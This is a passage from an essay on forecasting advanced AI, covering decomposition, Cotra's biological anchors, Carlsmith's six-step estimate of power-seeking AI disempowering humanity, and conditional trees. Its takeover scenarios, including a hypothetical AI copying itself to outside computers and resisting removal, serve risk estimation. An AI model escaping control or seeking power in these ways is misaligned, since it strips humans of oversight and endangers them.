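| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of quantities in the millions or billions, though only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. It worsened three of the four estimates of smaller quantities. For the large quantities, dividing one error ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about four-fold. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly 20-fold because they use the median difference between the two ratios. For the small quantities, where they put the harm at 458%, division gives a median error about 1.5 times as large.

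The question about Argentine immigrants shows how the method can fail. The middle half of the direct answers ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of the decomposed answers ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. People were as uncertain about each part as about the total, so they multiplied several poor guesses instead of making one. The median estimate of one part, the US population, was wrong by a factor of nearly two, though in practice a forecaster would look that figure up.

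Decomposition mainly helped by preventing enormous errors. It didn't make people precise. Those who answered in parts expected 32.6% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 9.0% did. For those who answered directly, the figures were 38.9% and 10.9%.

### How errors combine

Errors in a product multiply. If two parts are each 20% too high, the total is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. With five such parts, the total is about 2.5 times the true value. But if one part is too high and another too low by the same factor, the errors cancel.

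Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. So if k parts have independent errors and each is typically wrong by a factor of e, the total is typically wrong by a factor of about e^√k. If all the parts are wrong by a factor of e in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of e^k.

If an estimate is the product of three parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, the total will be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 when the errors are independent and by a factor of 8 when they all go the same way. In either case, decomposition is better than a direct guess that would be wrong by a factor of 10, but worse than one that would be wrong by a factor of 2. This fits the experiments, in which decomposition helped with the postcards and made no difference to the number of families.

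A weighted average is safer. If the hospital's estimates for mild and severe winters are both 20% too high, and its probabilities for the two kinds of winter are right, the overall estimate is also 20% too high.

Forecasters can make their errors more independent by taking the estimates for each part of a forecast from separate sources. This is difficult when one person estimates every part from her own views. Someone who overestimates how fast AI is improving will probably overestimate several parts of an AI forecast.

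### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of advanced AI by splitting a quantity is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. By transformative AI she meant AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford enough computation to train it, and split the question into four inputs:

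- how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020
- how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount
- how quickly computation would get cheaper
- how much a developer would spend on one training run

Cotra based her estimates of the computation on biology. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about thirty years, performs 10^24 operations. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans performed about 10^41. Other anchors lay between these, including some based on training a neural network as large as the brain. She weighted the anchors by judgement and reached a median date of about 2050.

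Some of the inputs have since proved fairly accurate. Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years, and later measurements of graphics chips came out close to that. She also assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. Estimates for the costliest runs that year reached several hundred million dollars, lower but of a similar size.

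She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that for language models the requirement had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

An error in one growth rate can move the forecast date by more than a decade. Suppose developers in 2020 needed ten billion times more computation than they could afford. If spending doubles every two years, and every two and a half years the price of computation halves and algorithms become twice as efficient, they close the gap in about 26 years. If algorithms instead double in efficiency every eight months, they close it in about 14. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Similar sensitivity to growth rates later came up in disputes over the model behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

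The largest uncertainty is in the amount of computation, where the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. GPT-4's training run used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, more than a human brain performs in thirty years, and few people think it produced transformative AI. That counts against the lowest anchor taken literally, though Cotra gave it little weight. Nobody has a measurement that would show which of the others is right. Her forecast therefore combines three rates that people can track with a starting quantity that they can't. Multiplying them gives the right answer if the inputs are right, but it can't make up for not knowing the starting quantity.

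### Lists of causes

The way people list the parts of an event can change their estimates. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in a 1978 study of fault trees, engineers' diagrams of the ways a system can fail. They asked people how often various problems would explain why a car won't start. The full diagram had six named causes, such as a flat battery, and a branch for "all other problems", to which people attributed an average of about 8% of failures to start.

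Other participants saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Judging by the answers to the full diagram, they should have given "all other problems" about 47%. They gave it 14% and assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still shown. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. People gave a branch a higher total probability when it was split into two.

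Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results, called support theory, in 1994. On their account, people judge the description of an event, and the probability they give it depends on how much support the description brings to mind:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to judge an event more likely when its description names the specific cases it covers, because they think of evidence they would otherwise have missed. In one experiment, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

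Someone who lists many ways AI could cause a catastrophe and adds up their probabilities is likely to get a higher total than someone who estimates the overall probability directly. The list may remind people of real dangers or may only inflate the estimate, and it is hard to tell which without outcomes.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives would take power from humanity by 2070. He split this event into a chain of steps and gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

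In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to forecast the same steps. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them as a team. The table gives the medians of their final forecasts.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build, at acceptable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 80% |
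| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
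| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%. If the right figure for each of the first five steps is a fifth higher than his, the product is about 13%. If each is a fifth lower, it is about 1.7%. The sixth can't rise by a fifth, since it would pass 100%. If errors of that size were independent, the answer would typically fall between about 3.4% and 7.7%. But they probably aren't independent, because all the figures reflect one person's general view of AI. Carlsmith notes that most of the people he discusses these questions with share his worries, and that this probably colours his judgement in ways he can't easily correct.

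In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five figures by only about 15% would double the product. With high-end figures at every step, he got about 40%.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three steps, which multiply to 42% in their forecasts and 21% in his. They were more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% in theirs and 25% in his. The steps let readers see that the dispute is mostly about whether dangerous AI systems would get far before people stopped them, rather than just that one estimate is much lower than the other. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends filling in another person's decomposition for this reason, and because it is easier to correct someone else's model than to build one.

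Some of the disagreement is over whether losing human control would be an existential catastrophe. This is largely an ethical question, as Carlsmith has pointed out, and no outcome could settle it. If the superforecasters had used his 95% for this step, the sixth, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

The superforecasters' median direct estimate of the chance that all six steps would happen was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Part of the gap could come from taking medians, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Splitting the event into steps could also have lowered their estimate. In answer to further questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those two figures imply at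 least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, though by a later date and from a differently defined system.

The same tree therefore gave 0.2% or 5% depending on who filled it in, and the people who gave the lower figure didn't fully accept it. A method that allows such different answers can't add much credibility to any one of them.

### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to cause human extinction, thinks forecasters should avoid such chains altogether. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or at most 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing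 the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

Silver knew that the later probabilities had to assume success at the earlier stages. Yudkowsky argues that people struggle to do this in imagination. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster thought, but someone who imagines the four successes revises their opinion less than someone who has watched them.

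Correcting only the last two stages would have raised Silver's forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%, so he could still have reasonably called the nomination unlikely. The change is bigger if each success raises the chance of the next. With stage probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the forecast would have been about 13%.

Yudkowsky adds that people avoid probabilities close to 100%. If someone splits an event with a 90% chance of happening into six steps, the steps need to average about 98% each. A forecaster who won't go above 90% on any step will give the event at most 53%, and less with more steps. Chains also leave out other routes to the same result. Trump, for example, won enough delegates at the fifth stage that he never had to face the sixth, a contested convention.

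Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate a ridiculous example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used conditional probabilities, and he saw only one plausible route to revival. He also had no motive to make the number small, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. He accepted that imagining oneself at a late stage is hard, and that this is a reason to trust the predictions less.

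Kaufman's best evidence is that businesses use such chains successfully. A company estimates what share of visitors to its website will open an account, what share of those will start an order and what share of those will pay, then multiplies the shares. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But companies can measure each share using thousands of earlier visitors, which no one can do for the steps from a powerful AI system to the loss of human control. The example therefore supports only chains whose steps have been measured.

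Carlsmith anticipated most of these criticisms. He calls his total a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe because it could happen without all six steps, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. To check whether the number of steps affected his answer, he also wrote versions with fewer premises and versions about things going well. He notes that a short argument can hide requirements that a long one states, and that some events do need many things to happen.

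The direction of the bias depends on how the forecaster words the chain. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, complains that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fail to avoid catastrophe, when he could ask how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that safe state had six requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, humanity would have a 26% chance of reaching it. A forecaster could then put the risk as high as 74% with equally moderate judgements at every step.

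AI forecasting systems also produce chains of conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a system that gave a 7% chance of US respiratory infections halving by 2040. The system's explanation listed steps that all had to succeed, from overcoming more than 200 cold-causing viruses to passing clinical trials and reaching mass use in time. The explanation doesn't show that the system multiplied probabilities for these steps, and 2040 is too far off for the forecast's score to help anyone choose a method now.

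### Conditional trees

Forecasters get no early feedback on a chain of distant events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a method meant to find questions that resolve sooner and bear on the distant one. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) outlines the study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The study's ultimate question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.

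Interviewers asked the experts for earlier events that would change their answer to the ultimate question. A forecaster can then estimate the probability of the ultimate event both if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 5% and thinks there is a 20% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 13%, and if not, she would lower it to 3%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her original estimate (0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 5%). Learning the answer would move her estimate by 3.2 percentage points on average, which makes the question much more useful than one that would move it by a tenth of a point.

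The institute had eight forecasters, whom it calls superforecasters, judge how informative such questions were. On average, they rated the trees' questions that resolve in 2030 nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). This is promising for choosing questions, but the sample was small and the ratings measure how far the forecasters expected to change their minds. The study couldn't test whether their final estimates of extinction would become more accurate.

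Even good questions may not resolve much disagreement. In a related project, the institute brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. Their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and the short-term question that best separated them was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

The trees still have advantages over Carlsmith's chain. Their branches are alternatives, so the forecaster takes a weighted average instead of multiplying a long series of probabilities, which pushes the answer towards zero. Some branches also resolve within a few years, so she can check how good her probabilities for them were.

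### Factors that someone has measured

The experiments support splitting a quantity that is hard to guess into factors that are easier to estimate, with values looked up where possible. A forecaster can use decomposition to estimate how much computation a new data centre could devote to training. A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running for 10^7 seconds (about four months) at 35% of full speed, would perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Engineers can measure each factor, and an error in the number of chips is largely independent of an error in their speed.

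None of these experiments tested whether people forecast events more accurately by multiplying conditional probabilities. The fault-tree and support-theory experiments suggest that people's answers will depend partly on how someone divides up the problem. A forecaster who presents a chain like Carlsmith's can't cite decomposition's track record to support premise 2, because that record comes from estimates of tobacco and wheat. Critics can use her chain to identify the step they reject, but they will need evidence about that step to decide who is right.

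## Whether reliability carries over to a new domain

Trend extrapolation, reference-class reasoning and decomposition have each done well on some subjects. A forecaster who uses one of them on AI also has to assume premise 3, that the method's reliability transfers to AI.

A method's reliability may carry over to a new domain fully, partly or not at all. Suppose a method has a Brier score of 0.15 on other subjects, where unaided judgement scores 0.23. On AI, the method might still score 0.15. It might score 0.24 while judgement scores 0.32, making it hardly better than always answering 50% but still better than judgement. Or it might do worse than judgement. The method has to stay accurate if the forecaster wants readers to believe her stated probabilities. Getting them to prefer her forecast to somebody's hunch requires much less, because the method only has to do better than unaided judgement.

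### Simple rules on many subjects

The best evidence that one kind of method can succeed on many subjects comes from statistical prediction rules. For example, a clerk can predict which applicants will do well at a college by adding each applicant's rank at school to their rank on an aptitude test. *In Praise of Epistemic Irresponsibility* (Bishop, 2000) reports that a simple weighting of these two figures outperformed admissions officers at several colleges.

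In 1996 the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl reviewed 136 studies in which experts and a rule made predictions about the same cases, and the rule had no more information than the experts. The subjects included medical diagnosis, parole violations, military training and the bankruptcy of firms. The rule was clearly better in 64 studies, about equal in 64, and clearly worse in eight. Bishop and Trout, in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, add that those eight had no common feature, so nobody could have known in advance which subjects to trust the experts on.

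The exact weights in such rules hardly matter. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave the cues random weights, requiring only that each one counted in the right direction, and the resulting rules still beat the experts. Any weights with the right signs predict about equally well when the problem is hard, the cues are fairly predictive and they partly repeat one another. Statisticians call this the flat maximum principle. Such a rule therefore doesn't need new weights for a new population. A college in another country could use the same sum, provided that good school marks still go with good college marks there.

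People also make the same kinds of errors in judgement whatever the subject. Loren and Jean Chapman took 45 drawings of people made by patients at a state hospital, paired them at random with six diagnoses and showed the pairs to psychology students. The students reported almost the same links between features and diagnoses that practising clinicians believed in, though the pairs contained none. Bishop and Trout also describe how people combine several cues badly in their heads and rarely learn that they were wrong. Forecasters of advanced AI get even less feedback than clinicians do, so there is little reason to expect their unaided judgement to be better.

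Bishop and Trout's theory of good reasoning, set out in *Strategic Reliabilism* (2008), requires robust reliability, which they divide into scope and consistency. Scope is the range of problems to which a strategy applies. A strategy is consistent if it is reliable in every part of that range that a user can recognise beforehand. Colour vision has a wide scope, but it is inconsistent because it does worse under artificial light. A person can make it more consistent by not trusting it indoors at night, which narrows its scope. A forecaster who extends cost trends only for technologies with a long history of falling costs also gives up scope for consistency.

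Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues measured how much accuracy different methods lose on unfamiliar cases. Their "Take the Best" rule guesses which of two cities has more homelessness by using the most reliable clue, rent control, and moves to the next clue only if the first doesn't separate the cities. Bishop gives results for 20 data sets, with subjects from school drop-out rates to the number of eggs in individual fish. On the cases used to set up the methods, Take the Best was right 76% of the time, and multiple regression, which weighs all the clues, was right 78% of the time. On cases held back from the same data sets, Take the Best fell to 71% and regression to 67%. However, moving to new cases in the same data set is a much smaller change than moving to a new domain such as AI.

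### A violence test in India

Psychologists developed the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-item checklist, using a group of violent psychiatric patients in Canada, and it later worked on non-psychiatric patients and on criminals in the United States. As far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tried it on violent criminals in India. They consider an official there who has to judge who will reoffend and has no time to test the checklist first. They concede that the checklist may be less accurate in India, and that both it and the official may do no better than chance. They still consider the checklist the better choice because it has done better than people in similar situations.

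A forecaster could make the same argument about AI. That argument gives readers a reason to prefer a tested method to a hunch, but no reason to believe that events the method forecasts at 80% will happen 80% of the time.

The claim that AI is too unusual for the method resembles what psychologists call a broken-leg objection. If a formula predicts how often a man goes to the cinema, and he breaks his leg, people should ignore the formula that week. In several studies, people who were allowed to override a successful rule saw exceptions where there were none and did worse than the rule alone. Experts did better than the rule only when they had a well-tested theory explaining why it would fail. Nobody has a theory of that quality about AI. However, the people in those studies were overriding the rule on the kinds of cases it had been tested on, whereas someone who doubts a cost trend's relevance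 to AGI is questioning whether the rule covers the case at all.

The philosopher Alan Goldman (not Alvin Goldman, who proposed process reliabilism) argued in his review of Bishop and Trout's book that their conclusions go beyond their evidence. They say that unstructured interviews make all kinds of hiring and admissions decisions worse, and call this one of the most robust findings in psychology. Goldman checked the four studies they cite. One, from 1947, had mixed results, two concerned only medical schools, and he could not trace the fourth. An interview might be useless for choosing medical students but still help in choosing salespeople.

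Later evidence partly supports him. In a 2022 review of hiring research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that unstructured interviews correlate with job performance at only 0.19. Their estimate for interviews that ask every candidate the same prepared questions was 0.42, higher than for tests of general mental ability. Bishop and Trout were right about unstructured interviews in general, but anyone who applied their finding to all interviews would have rejected one of the best tools available.

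Other critics question the theory itself. Stich (2006), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgement*, points out that false beliefs sometimes have better results than true ones, as when unrealistic optimism helps patients with HIV. This matters little for forecasts, because readers want them to be accurate. Buckareff (2008), in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology*, argues that the theory is too incomplete to replace the traditional questions of epistemology. Bishop and Trout rate ways of reasoning, so their theory applies to a particular belief only if we also assume that a belief is as good as the reasoning behind it. In forecasting, that assumption is safe only if the method is reliable for that kind of question.

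The main weakness of the case for applying these methods to AI is that the studies cover a wider range of subjects than of problem types. Nearly every rule predicted something about one person, firm or city out of many, and its designers had outcomes for others of the same kind, which they needed to learn which cues matter and in which direction. Forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to learn from.

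Reid Hastie and Dawes think simple rules succeed because causes in everyday social life mostly add up. Someone who diets and exercises, for example, loses roughly the sum of what each would achieve alone. On that view, the rules should do worse where causes strongly reinforce each other, as they would if AI systems sped up AI research. Bishop and Trout doubt this explanation because many successful rules use cues that don't cause the outcome. A student's college marks, for example, don't cause her success in graduate school. If they are right, the rules might still work where feedback is strong, but there would be no known explanation for their success.

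### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher John Norton denies that inference rules have a general reliability that could transfer to a new domain. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares "some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do" with "some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do". Both have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's". Chemists rely on the first inference after measuring a few samples, but the second is weak because "wax" names many different mixtures of hydrocarbons.

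Norton argues that the difference lies in facts about the materials. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, which justifies the inference about bismuth. There are exceptions, such as sulphur, which has forms with different melting points. Attempts to repair the general rule, for instance by limiting it to "uniform" things, either rely on unstated facts about particular cases or amount to the claim that the rule works where it works. Norton concludes that "all induction is local".

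Assuming that a trend will continue is not a reliable forecasting method in itself. The forecasts of solar-panel prices succeeded because of facts about solar panels, perhaps that many firms kept investing and finding small improvements. We can't infer from those facts whether AI systems will continue to handle increasingly long tasks.

But chemists learned the fact about elements by measuring many of them, and it also covers elements nobody has measured. A local fact can therefore cover a whole kind of thing, and evidence from some members can apply to a new one. Evidence from solar panels could apply to AI if both belong to a kind whose members improve steadily. The price of computation is a good candidate, since Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts included transistors. The length of task an AI system can complete is a weaker candidate, because it is a score on a set of tasks and not the cost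 of a product. Premise 3 is thus easier to defend for the inputs to AI than for its abilities.

Norton's theory also suggests that when an inference is doubtful, a forecaster should learn more about the facts it depends on. Suppose AI's abilities double every year only because developers triple their spending every year. A forecaster could then ask how long investors will pay for that. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $243 billion in five years, so she would have reason to expect a slowdown that the trend line doesn't show.

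Some philosophers think Norton goes too far in requiring local facts to justify every induction. He described an imaginary dome on which Newton's laws allow a ball at rest at the top to stay there for any length of time and then roll off without a cause. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction* (Peden 2021) discusses Richard Dawid's adaptation of this example, in which certain inductions seem reasonable although no local facts could justify them. Dawid suggests that bare induction has a small but important role in such cases. If so, a long record might be some evidence of reliability even when nobody can explain it.

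Norton accepts that a fact can license an inference whether or not the scientist is aware of it. Skeels explains in *A Tale of Two Nortons* that Norton's theory is supposed to end the demand for ever more justification by ending in facts, which, unlike beliefs, don't need justifying. A forecast of AGI could therefore be well founded without anyone being able to tell, and that wouldn't help readers decide whether to believe it.

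### Every method is equal in some worlds

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s, seem to rule out transfer to a new domain. They show that all methods of learning from data are, on average, equally accurate on unseen cases if every possible pattern in the world is given equal weight.

If a quantity either rises or falls each year, there are 16 possible sequences over four years. A forecaster who predicts that the fourth year will repeat the third is right in eight of them, and one who predicts a reversal is right in the other eight. A longer record doesn't help. Even after a hundred years of rises, one possible sequence continues with a rise and one with a fall, and the theorem gives them equal weight.

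A record of success is evidence about new cases only if some patterns are more likely than others. Premise 3 therefore needs some assumption about the world, because a method's score alone can't establish that its reliability transfers. But treating all patterns as equally likely is also an assumption, and a very strange one, since it implies that a century of sunrises is no evidence about tomorrow's. It also implies that a record on AI questions is no evidence about later AI questions, so critics who accept only such records can't rely on this assumption.

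### The extrapolator's circle

A more practical difficulty arises in biology and social science, where researchers often want to know whether a result from one population, such as mice or trial participants, holds for another. They call this extrapolation, but they don't mean extending a trend. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), notes that social scientists also call it external validity.

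Steel named the difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To use mice to find out whether a chemical harms people, a toxicologist needs to know that mice and people respond to it in the same way. But if she knew how people respond, she wouldn't need the mice. Likewise, forecasters can test whether extrapolating trends is reliable for solar panels, but to show that progress in AI resembles progress in solar panels in the respects that matter, they seem to need to know how AI progress will go.

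Steel thought researchers could escape the circle because establishing a resemblance often takes less knowledge than answering the original question. In his approach, comparative process tracing, researchers work out how a cause produces its effect in the animal, then compare animals with people only at the steps where a difference is likely to matter. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly any in mice. Scientists can compare how the livers of rats, mice and people break down the poison, and they don't have to poison anyone to do so. If people resemble rats at the decisive steps, rats are the better guide.

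According to *Models and mechanisms*, any such approach must explain how a conclusion can carry over between populations that differ in ways that affect the result, and how researchers can show that a model is suitable when they know little about the target.

AI forecasters can partly meet these demands. They can compare how investment responds to falling costs in the solar and AI industries, how many firms compete, and whether gains come from many small improvements or a few large ones. None of this requires knowing when AGI will arrive. It is harder to decide which differences matter. Toxicologists learned which ones matter from other poisons whose effects on people they already knew, but nobody has seen a technology begin to do its own research. If AI does so, its progress might speed up, or it might run into some other limit, such as the supply of chips. Predicting which of these will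 happen was a large part of the forecast's purpose.

Khosrowi (2021) points out in *What's successful extrapolation* that some extrapolation problems are much harder than others, and that strategies that work on easier ones can fail on them. Forecasts of advanced AI are towards the hard end because most of the process that would lead to AGI has not happened yet, whereas scientists studying the liver can examine one. Results about present systems raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many difficulties in research on large language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

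### Meta-induction and the need for a score

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposed a way of choosing between methods that assumes nothing about the world. He imagines a prediction game with many rounds, in which everyone can see each method's predictions and its score so far. A player he calls a meta-inductivist bases her predictions only on those of the other methods. She averages the predictions of every method that has so far scored better than she has, weighting each in proportion to its lead.

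Suppose a forecaster's average score so far is 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Trend extrapolation has scored 0.80, a reference class 0.75 and an astrologer 0.50. She gives the trend two-thirds of the weight, the reference class one-third and the astrologer none.

Schurz proved that a forecaster who weights methods by their past success will have an average score at most √(m/n) below that of the best method, where m is the number of methods and n the number of rounds. This holds even if the world is chaotic or an astrologer starts to outperform the other methods. With three methods, the shortfall is at most 0.5 after 12 rounds and at most 0.1 after 300. After only three rounds the limit is 1, which is the whole range of possible scores, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that point. It also does not show that the best method is accurate.

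The guarantee comes entirely from seeing the scores and shifting the weights. Forecasters of AGI have no scored rounds, so the formula gives them no protection. Counting rounds on other subjects doesn't help, because the theorem limits only the average over the whole game. If 1,000 questions on other subjects were followed by ten on AI, a player who lost every AI question by the largest possible margin would lower her average by about 0.01, well within what the theorem allows. The theorem therefore can't show that a method good at the first thousand questions will be good at the last ten.

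*A pragmatic justification for predictive methods* (Huegerich, 2025) makes the related proposal that people should use a predictive method that has succeeded, or could have succeeded, at similar predictions. The phrase "could have succeeded" means that hindcasts count as well as forecasts made at the time. Applying the proposal to AI depends on whether those earlier predictions are similar enough to predictions about AI, which is disputed.

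### Transfer as a reference class of its own

Any estimate of how well a method will transfer to a new domain is itself a reference-class forecast. The reference class is the domains where people have already tested the method, and the base rate is the share of those domains in which it did well. For example, someone who argues that extrapolation will probably work on AI because it worked on transistors, solar panels and beer is using a reference class of three domains.

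The argument therefore depends on reference-class reasoning, whose own reliability on AI is in doubt. This makes the argument circular when it is used to show that reference-class reasoning can be trusted, but not when it is used to support trend extrapolation or decomposition.

Philosophers distinguish an argument that assumes its conclusion as a premise from one that uses the rule it defends. The first kind can't justify its conclusion, but some reliabilists think the second can. James Van Cleve argued in the 1980s that if induction is reliable, a person who uses it to conclude that induction is reliable has a justified belief, because a reliable process produced it. The objection is that the same kind of argument can support a bad rule. A gambler might believe that whatever has failed so far is due to succeed. His rule has always failed, so by that rule it is due to succeed next time.

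A better test of whether the circle is vicious is whether the inquiry could have given a bad result. Roxanne could never have found a fault in her fuel gauge by checking it only against itself. Researchers who survey forecasting methods take the outcomes from sales ledgers or price records, not from the method, so they could find that a method that does best in one domain is no more likely than any other to do best in the next. Anyone using reference classes would then have to conclude that reliability doesn't transfer, even though the reasoning was circular in form. So the circularity isn't vicious for a reader who already accepts that past cases are some guide to new ones. The reasoning can't persuade someone who rejects that, but such a person has no better way of forecasting AI.

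The usual problem of choosing the class remains, and the number of domains is small even when the number of tests is enormous.

### Two attempts to measure transfer

Few researchers have measured transfer directly. In 1998 Robert Fildes, Michèle Hibon, Spyros Makridakis and Nigel Meade found that the broad lessons of Makridakis's first forecasting competition also held for a separate collection of telecommunications series. For example, complicated methods were not reliably better than simple ones, and the ranking of methods depended on how far ahead they forecast and on the error measure.

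The best method differed between the two domains. Robust Trend, which estimates a series' growth from the median of its past changes, did best on the telephone data but lost to ordinary exponential smoothing and damped smoothing on the original competition's series. The telephone series resembled one another more than the competition's did, so a method that suited one tended to suit the rest. A forecaster who had seen only the telephone results would have had strong evidence for choosing the wrong method for the competition's series. Similarly, extrapolating METR's time horizons beat a forecast of "no change", but following the usual advice about which years to fit made the forecast worse.

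Personnel psychologists have long studied whether a hiring test that predicts job performance at one firm also predicts it at another. For decades, the correlations between test scores and later performance varied so much between firms, even for the same job, that psychologists thought every employer had to run its own study. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of the variation came from small samples. If the true correlation is 0.25 at every firm and each study covers 68 workers, a typical size then, chance alone spreads about two-thirds of the results between 0.14 and 0.36. About one study in seventy would find that higher scores go with worse performance.

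Validity generalization subtracts the variation that chance would produce from the variation that researchers observe, leaving an estimate of how much the test's value really differs between workplaces. Suppose the correlations found in such studies average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.115. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.06 for the real differences. An employer who had never used the test could then expect a correlation of 0.25, give or take 0.06, without running a study.

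Schmidt and Hunter's main conclusion about tests of mental ability, that they help in most workplaces, has held up, but the effect is smaller than psychologists used to claim. In a 2022 review, Sackett and colleagues lowered the widely cited average correlation between test scores and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31. They found that earlier researchers had over-corrected for the fact that firms see results only for the people they hire.

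In both studies, a general advantage carried over better than its details. But a new firm resembles the firms already studied much more than AI resembles transport or geopolitics, and we can't use the measured variation between firms to estimate how much to allow for that difference.

### What an outside record is worth

Schmidt and Hunter's subtraction shows what forecasters would need to quantify how much reliability carries over to a new domain. The numbers in the following example are invented.

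Suppose researchers have tested a method in four domains and measured its advantage, the amount by which its Brier score is lower than a baseline's. Four quantities matter:

- The average advantage across the domains is 0.08.
- The uncertainty in that average, as a standard deviation, is 0.05.
- The true advantage differs between domains with a standard deviation of 0.10, so in some domains the method is worse than the baseline.
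- On a single question, luck moves the advantage by a standard deviation of 0.30.

In a fifth domain, the best guess for the method's advantage over the baseline is still 0.08. The variance of that estimate combines the uncertainty in the average with the spread between domains, 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, so the standard deviation is about 0.11. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the method has about a 76% chance of beating the baseline there.

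One resolved question in the new domain has a variance of 0.30² = 0.09. Dividing 0.09 by 0.0125 gives 7.2, so the outside record is worth about seven outcomes in the new domain. With ten questions in each of the four domains, the record is worth about 6 outcomes in the new domain, with a hundred about 7.1, and with a thousand about 7.2. The gain is small because extra questions measure the method's performance in those four domains more precisely but don't show how a fifth would differ. Even an unlimited number of domains would raise the figure only to 9, because the new domain could still be unusual.

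The earlier idea of counting each outside test as a fixed fraction of an AI test is therefore too simple. Here forty outside tests provide as much evidence as six AI outcomes, and increasing the number of outside tests to four thousand raises that to only seven.

So far the calculation treats AI as a fifth domain like the other four. Someone who thinks AI differs more than that can add variance to account for it. An extra standard deviation of 0.20 raises the variance from 0.0125 to 0.0125 + 0.20² = 0.0525. The table shows the results for several values of this extra standard deviation.

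| Added spread for AI's unlikeness | Outside record is worth | Chance of beating the baseline on AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 outcomes | 76% |
| 0.05 | 6.0 outcomes | 74% |
| 0.20 | 1.7 outcomes | 64% |
| 0.40 | 0.5 outcomes | 58% |

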